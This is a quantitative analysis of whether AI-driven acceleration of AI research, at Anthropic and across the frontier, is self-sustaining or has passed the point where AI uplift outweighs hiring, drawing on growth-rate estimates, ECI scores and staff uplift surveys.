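If overall progress has doubled its pace while computing power grows no faster than before, software efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast as before. Anthropic's growth rates are confidential, but rates for the whole frontier give a rough idea. Suppose that before October 2025 the computation used in training runs grew by 161% a year and software efficiency by 92%, so that effective compute grew by 253%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, effective compute grows by 481% a year. If computation still grows by 161%, software efficiency has to grow by 320%.

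The acceleration is then 228 percentage points. If 80% of it comes from AI, software would improve by 138% a year without AI, so AI makes it improve 2.3 times as fast.

Under the research law, software that improves 2.3 times as fast requires 2.3 times the research input if there is no parallelisation penalty. If that increase built up over the year from October 2025, research input grew at a continuous rate of 84%. With a parallelisation penalty (λ = 0.7), the laboratory needs 3.3 times the input, and the rate is 120%. The faster estimate of software progress, 179% a year, gives rates of 70% and 100% instead (own arithmetic). These rates are probably a little low, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, and keeping up the pace then takes more input.

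### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask in their September 2026 paper whether growth is already self-sustaining, and conclude that it probably isn't. They multiply three quantities, and growth sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

returns to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the returns to research 1. To estimate the last quantity, they compare many models' ECI scores with the computation used to train them. Each increase in training computation by a factor of e (about 2.7) goes with 6.5 more ECI points. They assume that better software has the same effect as more computation.

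Growth therefore sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Suppose software becomes twice as efficient. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the next models gain 0.69 × 6.5, or 4.5 points. At 15% per point, compounded continuously, this doubles research effort. With returns of 1, that doubles software efficiency again, which is just enough to keep the loop going.

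Nobody has measured the effort gained per point, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point. In the example above, the first doubling of software would then lead to a further gain of only 48%, then one of 25%, and progress would fade (own arithmetic).

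Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because staff probably overestimate their uplift and because labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% per point. The feedback would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself (own arithmetic).

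Ramez Naam is more sceptical still, estimating in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the feedback must become 5 to 10 times stronger. Given the 15% threshold, that would imply a current gain of 1.5% to 3% per ECI point, or a total uplift of 1.3x to 1.6x over the same 16 points. This is lower than Anthropic's employees report, but about what one would expect if AI helps mostly with coding.

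METR's later evidence still implies feedback several times too weak to sustain acceleration, even if Anthropic has doubled its pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year of progress equals 31 ECI points by the same conversion, or 42 with the faster estimate of software progress. Spreading the year's growth in uplift over those points gives 2% to 4% per point (own arithmetic).

The paper also outlines a different method but lacks the data to apply it. This method multiplies AI's share of research spending by a number for how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Past studies put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, so running AI researchers would have to take up between half and all of the research budget for the result to reach 15% per point. At a tenth of the budget, the result would be 1.5% to 3% per point, the same as Naam's range implies.

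The first term of the calculation is the least secure. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate that software efficiency triples every year, but their table also lists Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain each year. If research effort still triples, tenfold progress gives returns of 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the original 9% would be enough. With the sixfold gain of Ho and colleagues, the threshold is 9.4%, almost equal to the original 9% (own arithmetic). But excluding the gains that depend on ever larger training runs would lower the returns.

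The feedback is also getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models. Anthropic's staff report about twice the productivity gain from the latest internal model as from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling is accurate and applies to all research, it would pass the 15% threshold as long as the two models are less than 4.5 points apart (own arithmetic). I put little weight on this because the numbers come from the informal polls that METR distrusts.

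### Whether AI has passed the crossover

The crossover is a lower bar than self-sustaining growth. A laboratory's research input grows at the rate of its staff plus the rate of its uplift. If s is AI's share of growth on the tasks it already does, new staff account for (1−s) × g(L) and AI accounts for everything else. AI's part is larger when

g(uplift) > (1 − 2s) × g(L)

With staff growing by 86% a year, uplift has to grow by 86% a year if s is close to zero, but by only 43% if s is 25%. This means AI has to multiply researchers' output by a further 1.5 to 2.4 times every year. A large uplift that has stopped growing wouldn't be enough unless s was at least a half.

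The next table applies this test to the evidence (own arithmetic). The METR rows cover both estimates of software progress and values of λ from 0.7 to 1. The survey rows assume no uplift in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

| Reading of the evidence | Growth of uplift per year | Past the crossover with hiring? |
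| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical workers' reports, May 2026 | 27% to 55% | only near the top of the range, with a high s |
| Anthropic staff's reports, spring 2026 | 119% | yes |
| METR's lower bound, 1.3 times | 34% to 64% | only with a high s |
| With other laboratories' models, 1.4 times | 42% to 78% | depends on s |
| Central estimate, 1.9 times | 70% to 120% | yes, unless s and the growth of uplift are both low |
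| METR's upper bound, 3 times | 100% to 161% | yes |

On the central estimate, AI probably overtook hiring as the driver of compute efficiency growth at Anthropic during 2026. The automation index narrowly supports this. If AL4 work counts in full and k is 1, f is 26%, one percentage point above the threshold. The conclusion fails if the true acceleration is 1.4 or less and AI accounts for only a small share of growth on existing tasks. It is also weaker if AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused half, the central estimate would imply that uplift grew by only 38% to 63% a year.

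Staff growth matters as much as any of these measurements. The number of researchers and engineers in the whole sector grows by 21% a year, and at that rate every row in the table would pass the test. But an uplift measured at one of the most automated companies may not apply to the rest of the sector.

The result is less favourable to AI if human investment includes buying chips for experiments. Suppose experiments have a weight of 0.5 in research and spending on computing power grows by 131% a year. Those purchases add about 65 percentage points to the growth of research input. To match the human contribution, AI's uplift to overall research would then have to grow by 87% to 109% a year. METR's central estimate could fall on either side of that range, while the 1.4-fold estimate falls short. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff report would also fall short, because it applies only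 to labour, which has the other half of the weight, so its growth of 119% a year counts as about 60%.

Figures on research spending would narrow this range considerably. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of this spending that goes to capital. That would be most useful if spending on experiments were listed separately from spending on AI labour.
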